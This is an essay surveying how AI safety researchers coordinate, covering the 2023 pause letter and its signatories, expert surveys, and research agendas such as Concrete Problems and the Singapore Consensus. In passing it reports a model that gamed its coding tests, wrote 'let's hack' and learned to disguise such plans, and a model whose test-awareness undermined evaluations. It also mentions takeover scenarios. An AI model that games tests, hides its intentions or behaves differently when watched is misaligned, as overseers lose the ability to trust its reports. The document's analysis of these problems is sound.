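The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The letter called for a pause of at least six months in training more powerful systems. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, checked by independent auditors. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

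The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated material, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. It quoted OpenAI's recent statement that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and said that point had come. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research and the use of systems already on the market could continue.

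Fortune (2023) pointed out that the request did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, thought it was also unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". Both gaps matter because each company has reason to stop only if its rivals do. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed, told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was unlikely partly because the companies did not trust one another to keep to it. Fortune (2026) reports experts making the same argument about the July 2026 letter from AI company employees. The companies could in theory make conditional promises, as Tegmark's correspondents did, but those promises would be harder to check because a training run is much easier to hide than a missing name on a list.

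The letter had more than 1,800 signatures by 31 March, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, and more than 30,000 within six months. Struckman and Kupiec report over 50,000 after less than two months, possibly because their figure includes names that the institute had not yet checked. Some early names were false. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that impostors had signed as Sam Altman, Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun before the institute cleaned up the list and began holding back new names until it had verified them. This is a serious fault in a list meant to show who else is worried, because false names might persuade a reader to sign.

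Some genuine signatories distanced themselves from the text within days. The psychologist Gary Marcus told Reuters that the letter wasn't perfect but that its spirit was right. Emad Mostaque, chief executive of Stability AI, wrote on Twitter that he didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea. Yoshua Bengio defended the request for a pause at a press conference and argued that governments and other bodies needed the time to understand and audit AI systems.

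Some of the strongest criticism came from researchers whose work the drafters had cited. Mitchell, Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru had written a 2021 paper, known as "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of large language models. Bender objected that the paper was about the concentration of power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information and natural environments, not about AI becoming too powerful. The group's published reply, which DAIR Institute (2023) hosts, agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another of the cited researchers, told Reuters that AI didn't need to reach human-level intelligence to worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war. Tegmark answered that citing someone for one sentence doesn't imply that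 they endorse the letter. That is true, but readers who saw these names in the notes could easily have taken them for supporters.

Critics also thought the letter might do harm. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton argued that exaggerating AI's capabilities would encourage companies to lock down their models, which would make security problems harder to fix. Gebru found it ironic to ask for a pause on anything more powerful than GPT-4 while ignoring so many concerns about GPT-4 itself. Dan Hendrycks, whose work the letter also cited, supported it and said it was sensible to consider unlikely events that would be devastating.

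No pause followed. A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote on the institute's behalf in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Gizmodo (2023) had already joked that the supposed pause was more like a starting gun. Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause.

### Why people signed it

Most of the signatories didn't expect a pause, judging by the few who explained themselves to Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec. They wrote the study for an MIT course in spring 2023, and it has not been peer reviewed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all the early ones from MIT, 143 people in total. They received 37 contributions, a response rate of about 26%, and interviewed 21 people.

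Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several doubted that a pause was the right step. Most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, who works on AI at the University of the Witwatersrand, said that people obviously don't agree with everything in such a document, and that he had signed because its sentiment on average matched his beliefs.

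These signatories agreed on much less than the letter contained, mainly that AI development was moving too fast and that the free market could not fully govern it. They signed with particular audiences in mind. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave cautious companies some cover. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators because he thought a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably in unfamiliar situations, would have been happy if the letter drew public attention to the risks and to proposed regulations, even if no moratorium followed.

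Their worries varied just as much. Vardi worried about phishing emails and political polarisation, and Rosman about fraudsters who clone people's voices. Others brought up job losses, users' emotional attachment to chatbots, the treatment of low-paid content moderators, and the power of a few companies. James Koppel, a software researcher, was among the minority who worried most about extinction. He argued that nobody should develop systems more powerful than GPT-4 if there was even a 1% chance that they would wipe out humanity. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive who signed the same letter, wanted regulators to be able to examine companies' training data and methods, but he didn't want OpenAI or any other company to stop its work.

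This sample cannot show how common each view was among all the signatories. Struckman and Kupiec call it exceptionally small and biased. About three-quarters of the people they emailed did not respond, and those with the most complicated feelings about the letter may have been the most eager to talk. Early signatories, many of whom the institute had approached personally, may also differ from the tens of thousands who signed later. The interviews took place mainly in late April and early May, after weeks of public criticism, so some people may have played down their support for a pause once it was clear that none was coming. But the interviewees read and approved the passages about themselves, so misquotation is unlikely.

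A list of signatures can make it common knowledge that someone like Vardi signed, but not what he thought of the letter. Struckman and Kupiec complain that the public put most of the signatories into one generic category of supporters. The signatories could have made the same mistake about one another, which would be another case of pluralistic ignorance. Someone who signed despite the talk of lost control could have assumed that the others signed because of it.

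### Asking people who did not sign

A list of signatures also doesn't show how many people had the chance to sign. A thousand signatures suggest wider agreement if the organisers asked 1,200 people than if 20,000 people saw the text, but organisers seldom publish these figures. Surveys and interviews avoid this problem because researchers choose whom to ask and record who answers. Researchers can also ask about each claim separately.

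*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports on a survey emailed to 1,090 people with experience or publications in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. Field received 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

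| Statement (shortened) | Share who agree | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
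| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The respondents mostly agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and few thought safety work was a waste of time. They disagreed about whether the risks are overstated, how far away AGI is, and whether people could simply switch off a misbehaving system. Field found that answers tended to cluster around two views, one of AI as a tool that people control and the other of AI as an agent that people might not control.

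The first and third rows overlap. If the same people answered both questions, and 77% think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks while 43% think those risks are overstated, then at least 20% think both. These views are compatible, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. But an organiser could recruit these respondents to sign a statement of concern, and a critic could recruit the same people to sign a statement against alarmism.

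The least concerned respondents also knew least about the ideas behind AI safety. Among all respondents, 63% knew no more than the name of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Field concludes that explaining such concepts better would help. It might, but the correlation could also arise because people who are already worried read more about the subject.

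About 90% of the people Field emailed did not reply. The 77% who agreed with the first statement in the table are roughly 85 people. The true figure for everyone he asked could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the people who did not reply agree, to 98%, if they all do. Neither extreme is likely, but people who care about AI risk in one way or another were probably more likely to reply. The averages for safety researchers come from about ten people at most, most of them from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. Field cites a far larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. That result also suggests that serious concern is widespread but far from universal.

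Interviews can reveal disagreements that a fixed list of statements would miss. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Their opinions are now dated, since they were discussing GPT-4 and guessing about its successors. All of them at least partly accepted that AI might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so they were the sort of people who might have signed the extinction statement. But they disagreed about how such a catastrophe would happen. Seven found it plausible that an AI system with the wrong goals would seize control, and two explicitly rejected that scenario. One of those two, Alex Turner, thought an AI takeover was possible only if a human asked for it. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1% and was more worried about permanent, extreme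 inequality, which she put at about 5%.

They also disagreed about remedies. Three wanted to slow AI development in some way, and three thought that campaigning for a pause was a mistake. Belrose argued that a pause would force safety researchers to test their ideas on weak models and drive some development into places with looser rules. McLean warns against reading silence on a subject as opposition, because he did not ask everyone about everything. He chose his interviewees partly for their diversity of opinion, and nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential group with especially pessimistic views.

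Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded that institute, did sign the extinction statement. He told Fast Company that it sounds true both to people who think the problem is more or less under control and to people who expect AI to kill everyone by default, and called it "a tent large enough to include me". McLean's interviews show how many disagreements such a broad statement can accommodate.

### What followed the letter and what it caused

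Many policy measures followed the pause letter. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that by September 2023, voters were repeatedly telling pollsters they were concerned about AI, the White House had obtained safety commitments from technology companies, and regulators from Europe to China were hurrying to finish their rules. Aguirre's review the following March added that President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI summit, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act.

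Aguirre did not claim that the letter caused any of these. His organization, the Future of Life Institute, came closer in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), which credited the letter with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". But the letter came out four months after ChatGPT and in the same month as GPT-4. Either product could have alarmed voters and politicians by itself, and Field notes that the release of ChatGPT significantly changed how experts saw AI's progress. Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement followed the letter within about two months. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so the letter could at most have influenced its later stages.

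A match between what the drafters requested and what governments later did is also weak evidence of influence. Emily Bender and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" say they had proposed watermarking in 2021, so a government that took up the idea could have got it from them. Tegmark pointed to a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, but a single poll does not show that opinion had changed, let alone why.

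Some effects are easier to establish because the people involved named the letter as their reason. Thousands of people signed it, the researchers it cited published objections, and journalists asked politicians and executives about a pause. The letter started a public argument about slowing AI down, which Tegmark counted as a success. He also said it had made politicians comfortable asking questions about AI and led to Senate hearings. Both claims are plausible, though he was judging his own campaign.

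The letter may also have done harm. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that it had damaged the drafters' credibility with AI developers, whose help they would need. He accused them of "virtue signaling" by implying that only they cared about humanity. Any such damage did not stop Altman and Hassabis from signing another group's warning two months later, though that warning contained no demand.

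The letter's effect on the companies' speed is even harder to judge. Reiner thought they had slowed down, but he admitted that nobody could know whether they would otherwise have gone even faster. Gizmodo's description of the letter as a starting gun is similarly hard to confirm, because the companies had strong commercial reasons to accelerate with or without it.

Researchers could get better evidence from officials' records of what they read before drafting a rule, or from polls that asked the same question just before and just after a statement. They could also run an experiment in which some people, chosen at random, see a statement and its signatories while others see neither. Field did something similar in his survey, giving each respondent one of four passages to read and asking for their opinions before and after. Such an experiment can show whether a text changes the mind of someone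 reading it alone. To measure the effect of common knowledge, researchers would also have to tell some participants that their colleagues had seen the same list, and see whether those participants became more willing to speak up.

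## How a research programme coordinates work

A research agenda describes a set of problems, and other people decide separately whether to study them, fund them or hire for them. Their decisions are coordinated because they all start from the same description. Someone can follow an agenda for years without signing it or telling its authors.

### From a broad worry to a job

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a short agenda that many later researchers used. Everything that AI might do wrong is too large a subject for a thesis or a grant, so they considered only accidents, in which designers have one goal in mind and the system they build does something harmful that they did not expect. They sorted accidents by the point in the design process at which something goes wrong. *Understanding and Avoiding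 AI Failures* (2021) lists the five problems they arrived at, which are easiest to picture with their own example of a household cleaning robot:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter.
- Reward hacking: it earns a reward whenever it sees no mess, so it covers the mess or stops looking.
- Scalable oversight: its owner can't check everything it does, so it has to learn from occasional feedback.
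- Safe exploration: while trying out new techniques, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional change: it learned to clean in a factory and uses the same harsh methods in an office.

A specialist in exploration can now work on the wet mop while somebody else worries about the vase.

Naming the parts of a research programme helps researchers who don't know each other find one another's work. A search for "reward hacking" will turn up papers from unfamiliar laboratories, but it will miss work that uses another name. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025), a yearly survey of the field, used a search of preprints for the word "alignment" and notes that some academics use "steerability" instead.

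Shared tests help researchers coordinate more closely. The AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated environments, include a task in which an agent must get from one place to another without irreversibly changing its surroundings. Two laboratories that have never been in contact can both run this task and compare their scores to learn which method better avoids side effects in the simulation, though perhaps not which would do so in the real world.

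Funders, students and employers can all use the same headings. A funder can invite proposals on scalable oversight and compare them, a student can choose it as a thesis topic that reviewers will recognise, and a company can advertise for someone who has studied it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the written version of the yearly survey, sets out newcomers' options and the standing criticisms of each. Each such choice makes the next more likely, because a funded student publishes papers that make the topic look established. Unlike Ana and Ben, a student can start work on reward hacking without a promise from anyone.

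### Lakatos and the protected core

The philosopher Imre Lakatos used "research programme" in a narrower sense. He argued around 1970 that when a theory first fails, scientists protect a core of central claims and revise the assumptions that connect it with observations, and that they are right to do so. Newtonian astronomers treated the laws of motion and gravitation as their core. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they kept the laws and questioned the assumption that they knew all the planets, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to its calculated position. Astronomers later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain oddities in Mercury's orbit, but nobody found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity explained the orbit without one.

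Lakatos called a programme progressive if its revisions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if researchers only patch it after each failure.

Some branches of AI safety fit this description well. The core claim of work on scalable oversight is that people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves if they have the right help. One proposed form of help is debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person or a weaker system judges. If the judges in an experiment pick too many wrong answers, researchers usually change the rules of the debate or give the judges more computing power rather than conclude that supervision is impossible.

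Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI Development for the Public Interest* that AI safety formed around the danger of extinction, fair machine learning formed around inequality, and research on robots and vehicles that operate among people formed around physical accidents. They say each field developed technical methods for its danger without asking whether it had understood that danger correctly.

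A broad agenda such as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has no core in Lakatos's sense, meaning a set of claims about the world from which scientists can derive predictions. Its contributors share the aim of making AI safer, which no experiment can refute. Such an agenda is closer to a collection of Lakatosian programmes, some of which contradict one another.

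Lakatos's test is also easier to apply to the problems on an agenda than to the solutions. In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and his co-authors expected the problems they described, including reward hacking, to become more important as AI advanced. The Singapore Consensus cites a later system that looked for flaws in the way its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and passed the tests without solving the task. When its developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to disguise them. The prediction about reward hacking was therefore successful. But researchers can seldom confirm a solution in the same way, because when a solution works, the result is mostly that harm doesn't occur, which could have other causes.

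### Three agendas compared

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) contains the priorities that accompanied the 2015 open letter. Its topics are meant as examples of useful research, not a complete list. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark also defended the agenda against people who had called it "anti-AI".

Amodei and his co-authors were more selective, picking out problems that were ready for experiments straight away. They had surveyed 170 papers, according to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe.

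The Singapore Consensus involved far more people. A planning committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Dawn Song, prepared a draft from the *International AI Safety Report* and at least 13 other lists of research priorities, from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, government bodies and academics. They sent the draft to everyone attending a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, where more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it. The committee then revised it several times in response to comments. The published account of this process mentions no vote like the one at Asilomar. The contributors included Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, all in their personal capacities.

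The 2016 paper gave researchers five problems to choose from. The Singapore text drew on so many sources and contributors that the agenda grew to dozens of problems. Almost any safety researcher can find their own work in the text, which makes it easy to accept but a weak guide to what to work on next.

The three groups drew different boundaries. The 2015 priorities included work for economists and lawyers, but the 2016 paper was almost entirely about machine learning. It left out deliberate misuse because it defined an accident as something the designers did not intend. Raji and Dobbe took three of its problems, matched each with a real case, and looked for parts of the case that the existing framework did not address. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a later list by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that added monitoring and systemic safety, meaning the safety of the wider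 setting in which people use an AI system. The Singapore organisers included studies of AI's effects on jobs and mental health but excluded policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars. They stressed that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient.

They could include subjects that experts disagreed about. On loss of control, they quoted the *International AI Safety Report*, which says that some experts consider it implausible within the next several years and others consider it likely. They then listed better ways of assessing the risk as a research topic. People who would not sign the same claim about loss of control could still agree that somebody should investigate it.

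The grants that followed the 2015 letter are the easiest consequence to trace. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research that January, and in July the institute announced about $7 million for 37 projects. The grants also depended on a donor, so they cannot be attributed to the priorities alone.

Later authors also related their work to the earlier agendas. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger wrote that many of their research directions could be seen as approaches to the broader priorities of 2015. The Singapore glossary distinguishes validation (whether engineers built the right system) from verification (whether they built the system right), as Russell and colleagues had done ten years earlier. Both terms are standard in systems engineering, so the overlap is weak evidence of influence, though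 Russell and Tegmark helped plan the Singapore text.

The Singapore meeting led to a second one in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) made societal resilience, a short subsection the year before, a fourth main area because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and ensuring people can interrupt it. A research agenda can lead to new safeguards, but it does not give developers a reason to use them. The new edition acknowledges that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods and that they need stronger incentives to use them.

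### One item, two incompatible projects

Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model, in which the model learns from a vast collection of data. Common collections contain abusive and even illegal material. Researchers have found that harmful data in pretraining sometimes makes the resulting model less safe and sometimes safer. The research agenda in the Singapore Consensus therefore includes work on how the contents of the data affect the model's behaviour.

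Suppose two groups take up this item. The first thinks a model can't reveal what it never learned, so it filters out dangerous material before training. The second thinks a model has to know what dangerous material looks like to recognise and refuse it, so it keeps the material, adds warnings, and trains the model afterwards to behave well.

Both groups are doing what the agenda asks, but no developer can use both methods on the same material in the same model. If the first group is right, the second group's model contains knowledge that an attacker might extract. This danger is greatest with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because a few dozen steps of further training on harmful data can often undo their safeguards. The first group's model, however, may fail to detect harmful requests if the second group is right.

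The groups could train two otherwise identical models and compare them. The answer might depend on the material, since a model could need to recognise insults but have no use for instructions on making a pathogen. It might also depend on the model's size, and few groups can afford to train a very large model twice.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* leans towards the first group on some kinds of material. Its priorities include shared filters for weapons-related content and child sexual abuse material, and it describes filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from a model after release. The second group can still pursue its method on other kinds of harmful data, or try to show that the filters are a mistake, without leaving the programme.

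### How varied the field is

Two surveys of AI safety research give very different pictures of the field, mainly because they draw on different sources. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) emphasises peer-reviewed papers, whereas the other, a yearly survey, relies heavily on preprints and online forums.

| | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety |
|---|---|---|
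| Where they looked | Two databases of academic papers, plus the citations of 11 influential works | Preprints, online forums, blogs, publication lists and conferences |
| Period | Up to 1 November 2023 | 2025 |
| Items found | 2,783 | More than 3,000 |
| Items kept | 383 papers | About 800 links |
| How they sorted them | By type of risk and by method | By research agenda |

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for papers that combined a term for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", then removed those that were not clearly about making AI safe or that applied only to one narrow use. They sorted the rest into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, where faulty or unusual data causes a system to make errors, followed by a lack of monitoring. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. Most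 of the papers proposed and tested practical algorithms, and about a tenth offered theoretical ones with proofs.

The choice of sources and search terms partly explains this result. A search for "robust" returns much ordinary machine learning research, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge leaving out forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss existential risk most. Their 11 starting points included the 2015 priorities and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so the early agendas also influenced the later measurement of the field.

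The yearly survey grew from about 200 links in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, partly because the team looked harder. *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counts the agendas that could help with each difficulty one school of thought considers central. It lists 24 for specifying human values but only six for corrigibility, which means getting a system to accept correction or shutdown. The evaluations page, *Evals* (2025), lists 34 papers on testing what models can do in general, 13 on whether they can act autonomously, and six on whether they have knowledge useful for weapons of mass destruction.

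These counts are rough. The team spent about two hours on each entry, mostly outside its members' specialities, and used a language model to help filter and sort the links. One commenter on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* reported that the entry on their organisation gave invented titles for three of its outputs and cited a critique that did not seem to exist. The survey is useful for discovering agendas, but its links are worth opening before citing any paper it lists.

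Researchers in the same area also disagree. Some people in interpretability want to reverse-engineer a model completely, while *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) applies simpler tools to specific dangers, such as hidden goals, and judges the tools by whether they help.

### How broadly to define AI safety

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want a broad definition of AI safety. They argue that tying it to existential risk excludes people who work on safety for other reasons, gives the public a mistaken idea of the field, and makes those who doubt the existential predictions resist safety measures in general. They would treat AI safety as the latest branch of technological safety, alongside the safety of aircraft and medicines. They do not want researchers to stop studying existential risk.

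Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, define the field more simply. A project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This includes work on bias and privacy as well as AI takeover. It excludes research with other goals, such as work on whether a government may legitimately let a machine decide someone's case, or on how AI could improve political representation.

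Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare this definition with two rivals. One limits AI safety to catastrophic risks from future systems, which is how many researchers use the term even when they state a broader definition. The other makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering. They object that the engineering definition excludes proposals to license large models and philosophical arguments about why an AI system might seek power, since neither uses engineering methods. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's proposal is close to the engineering definition, although their own review counted some purely philosophical papers as AI safety. The two pairs of writers would therefore draw the field's boundary differently, even though both want it to be broad.

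The boundary influences which papers researchers read, whom they work with, which projects funders consider, and whom legislators invite as experts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore judge a definition partly by whether using it would reduce harm. They also want researchers on social harms and on catastrophic harms to take part in the same political discussions.

Someone who prefers the narrow definition could reply that it protects a neglected subject. Companies already have a commercial reason to make image classifiers work on blurred photographs. If this counts as AI safety, a funder could spend a whole safety budget on it and nothing on loss of control. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would have funders judge every project on its merits, whatever its category. That is reasonable, but the merits depend on how to weigh a harm that is already happening against an uncertain one that could be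 far larger, and the camps disagree about this. A shared definition would put their proposals in the same category, but it would not settle which ones to fund.

### Where programmes fail

Researchers who work on different parts of an agenda have no common measure of progress. One group might show that debate helps judges reach the right answer more often, and another that an interpretability tool finds a hidden flaw in a model, but these results can't be compared on a single scale. Even within one area, tests become less useful over time. Casper and colleagues note that developers and researchers keep introducing benchmarks, gaming them and exhausting them. They also report that Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 remarked so often on being tested that Apollo's evaluations could not give reliable evidence about the model's alignment.

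Nobody is in charge of preventing duplicated work either. Even attempts to map the field have been duplicated. In *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI offered a personal classification of the field and asked for corrections. A commenter replied that their own group had done something similar the year before, in a paper that linked to several earlier attempts. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh similarly point out that mechanistic interpretability overlaps with older research called "explainable AI". Some repetition is useful because a second group may find an error in the first group's result, but people who don't know about the earlier work can't deliberately check it.

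A programme can also depend too heavily on its founders. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute promoted "agent foundations", the mathematical study of idealised agents. According to one commenter on John Wentworth's essay about the field, when the institute in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that all such approaches were hopeless. The failure was some evidence against the approach, but the commenter also blamed poor organisation and too little attention to earlier research, problems that another group might avoid.

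### Wentworth's streetlight

The most contested complaint is that researchers drift towards problems they can solve. Wentworth, an alignment theorist, argues this in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He compares most of the field to the drunk in the old joke who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. He had hoped alignment would settle on a paradigm, a shared framework of the kind the historian Thomas Kuhn described in mature sciences, and then progress faster. He thinks this partly happened, but around the wrong problems.

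Wentworth uses two imaginary newcomers to explain how the field drifts towards easy problems. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. She learns why the problem is so hard, realises she has made no progress, and moves to another subject. Bob spends the same months on debate and produces some small but tangible results. He carries on, and funders keep paying him because they can see his results but cannot measure how much either person has improved humanity's chances. If this happens often enough, most of the field ends up working on easy problems. Wentworth adds that a company racing to build advanced AI will tend to adopt whichever theory of safety is most compatible with racing.

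Selection is only part of Wentworth's explanation. A third newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders how to manage without trustworthy sensors, sees no way to begin, and turns back to something easier before she has really thought about the problem. Wentworth blames recruitment through university clubs linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. He thinks people need roughly the technical range of a postdoctoral physicist to make progress on the hard problems, and he would like such people to form a largely separate community.

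He assumes that most researchers are searching in the wrong place and links to other essays for the argument. His model cannot establish this by itself. He admits that selection favours easy problems even when they are the right ones, so his model predicts that researchers will crowd around tractable problems whether or not he is right about those problems' value.

In the replies to *The Field of AI Alignment*, AI researcher Leo Gao was sympathetic to part of Wentworth's criticism but accused him of a "nirvana fallacy", rejecting real progress because it falls short of an ideal. Gao recalled that specialists in language and vision had long insisted that neural networks captured only the surface of language, a view that became harder to defend as the networks improved. He also argued that most work in any field is poor. Wentworth agreed, but said that in alignment the poor work was also the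 most popular. Gao answered that popularity had been a bad guide in AI's own development, where many academics disliked GPT-2 and hardly anyone noticed an important paper on scaling when it came out.

Gao suggested that interpretability might likewise matter a great deal. Wentworth largely agreed, and said he did not usually count it as part of the work he was criticising. He thought interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the world had about ten times as much time as he expected. This considerably narrows their disagreement about interpretability, since Wentworth mainly doubts that researchers will finish in time.

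Other critics defended Bob. One thought Wentworth was far too confident that debate would fail, since theoretical objections about the worst case do not rule out that a combination of imperfect methods could work in practice. Another pointed out that research on the supposedly hard problems often lacks experimental feedback, so researchers may produce elegant mathematics of no practical use and not find out for years. A later reviewer who marked the essay down said Wentworth was wrong about the technical backgrounds of people in a leading training programme, and that much of what he called streetlighting was a sensible preference for tractable problems. A more favourable reviewer found his account of Carol insightful but doubted that everyone should aim directly at the central problem, because people with good judgement can also do valuable work by following their curiosity.

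Alice's case is the hardest for funders. One commenter noted that if good work can look unproductive for years, it is difficult to decide whom to support and to persuade others to pay. Lakatos urged patience with young programmes but did not say how long it should last, and a funder needs a time limit to decide whether to renew Alice's grant.

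## How much agreement helps a field find the truth

Whether a funder should renew a researcher's grant depends partly on what other researchers are working on. A thirtieth researcher on debate may add less to the field than a second one on eliciting latent knowledge, even if debate is more likely to work. Philosophers of science have built mathematical models of this trade-off, but the models cover what people research and not which consensus statements they sign.

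### Dividing researchers between two methods

Suppose a field has two methods for solving a problem. With enough people working on each, method A will succeed with probability 0.6 and method B with probability 0.3. If everyone chooses A because it is more likely to succeed, the field has a 0.6 chance of a solution. If the field has enough people to try both, and the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.72.

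This result depends heavily on the assumption that A and B work independently. The chance that at least one works is still 60% if B works only where A does, but rises to 90% if B works only where A fails. A second method is therefore most valuable when its weaknesses differ from the favourite's. Some safety methods may share a weakness. If models behave differently when they recognise a test, as Apollo's trouble with Claude 4.6 suggests they might, every method that relies on watching them in tests could fail at once.

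Kitcher (1990) made the general argument in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* with a story about chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. They all agree that X-rays give an individual chemist the better chance of success, so each of them, being rational, uses X-rays. The problem remains unsolved because, in the story, only model-building could have solved it.

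He then worked out how many people each method should have. In one version, a method with *n* people succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where *p* is its chance with unlimited effort and *k* measures how quickly it responds to extra people. Each new person adds less than the one before. Kitcher assumes, to keep the algebra short, that the two methods cannot both work. For a field of *N* people, the best number to put on A is then:

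n = (kN + ln p_A − ln p_B) / 2k

With the probabilities above, 20 researchers and *k* = 0.1, the formula gives about 13.5.

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that the field succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 52% |
| 18 | 2 | 56% |
| 13 | 7 | 59% |
| 10 | 10 | 57% |

With the same figures but seven or fewer researchers, everyone should work on A, the best method. The case for variety is therefore weaker in a very small field.

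Nobody assigns researchers to methods in this way, but Kitcher thought ambition might produce some of the same division. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of being that person. When all 20 chemists use A, each has a 2.6% chance of the prize. A chemist who moves to B alone has a 2.9% chance. A second chemist also gains by moving, but a third doesn't, so the field settles at 18 and 2, which is better than unanimity but short of the best division.

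Ambition can fail to draw anyone to a method that needs a critical mass of people, because a researcher who switches to it alone achieves nothing. Kitcher's solution is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once.

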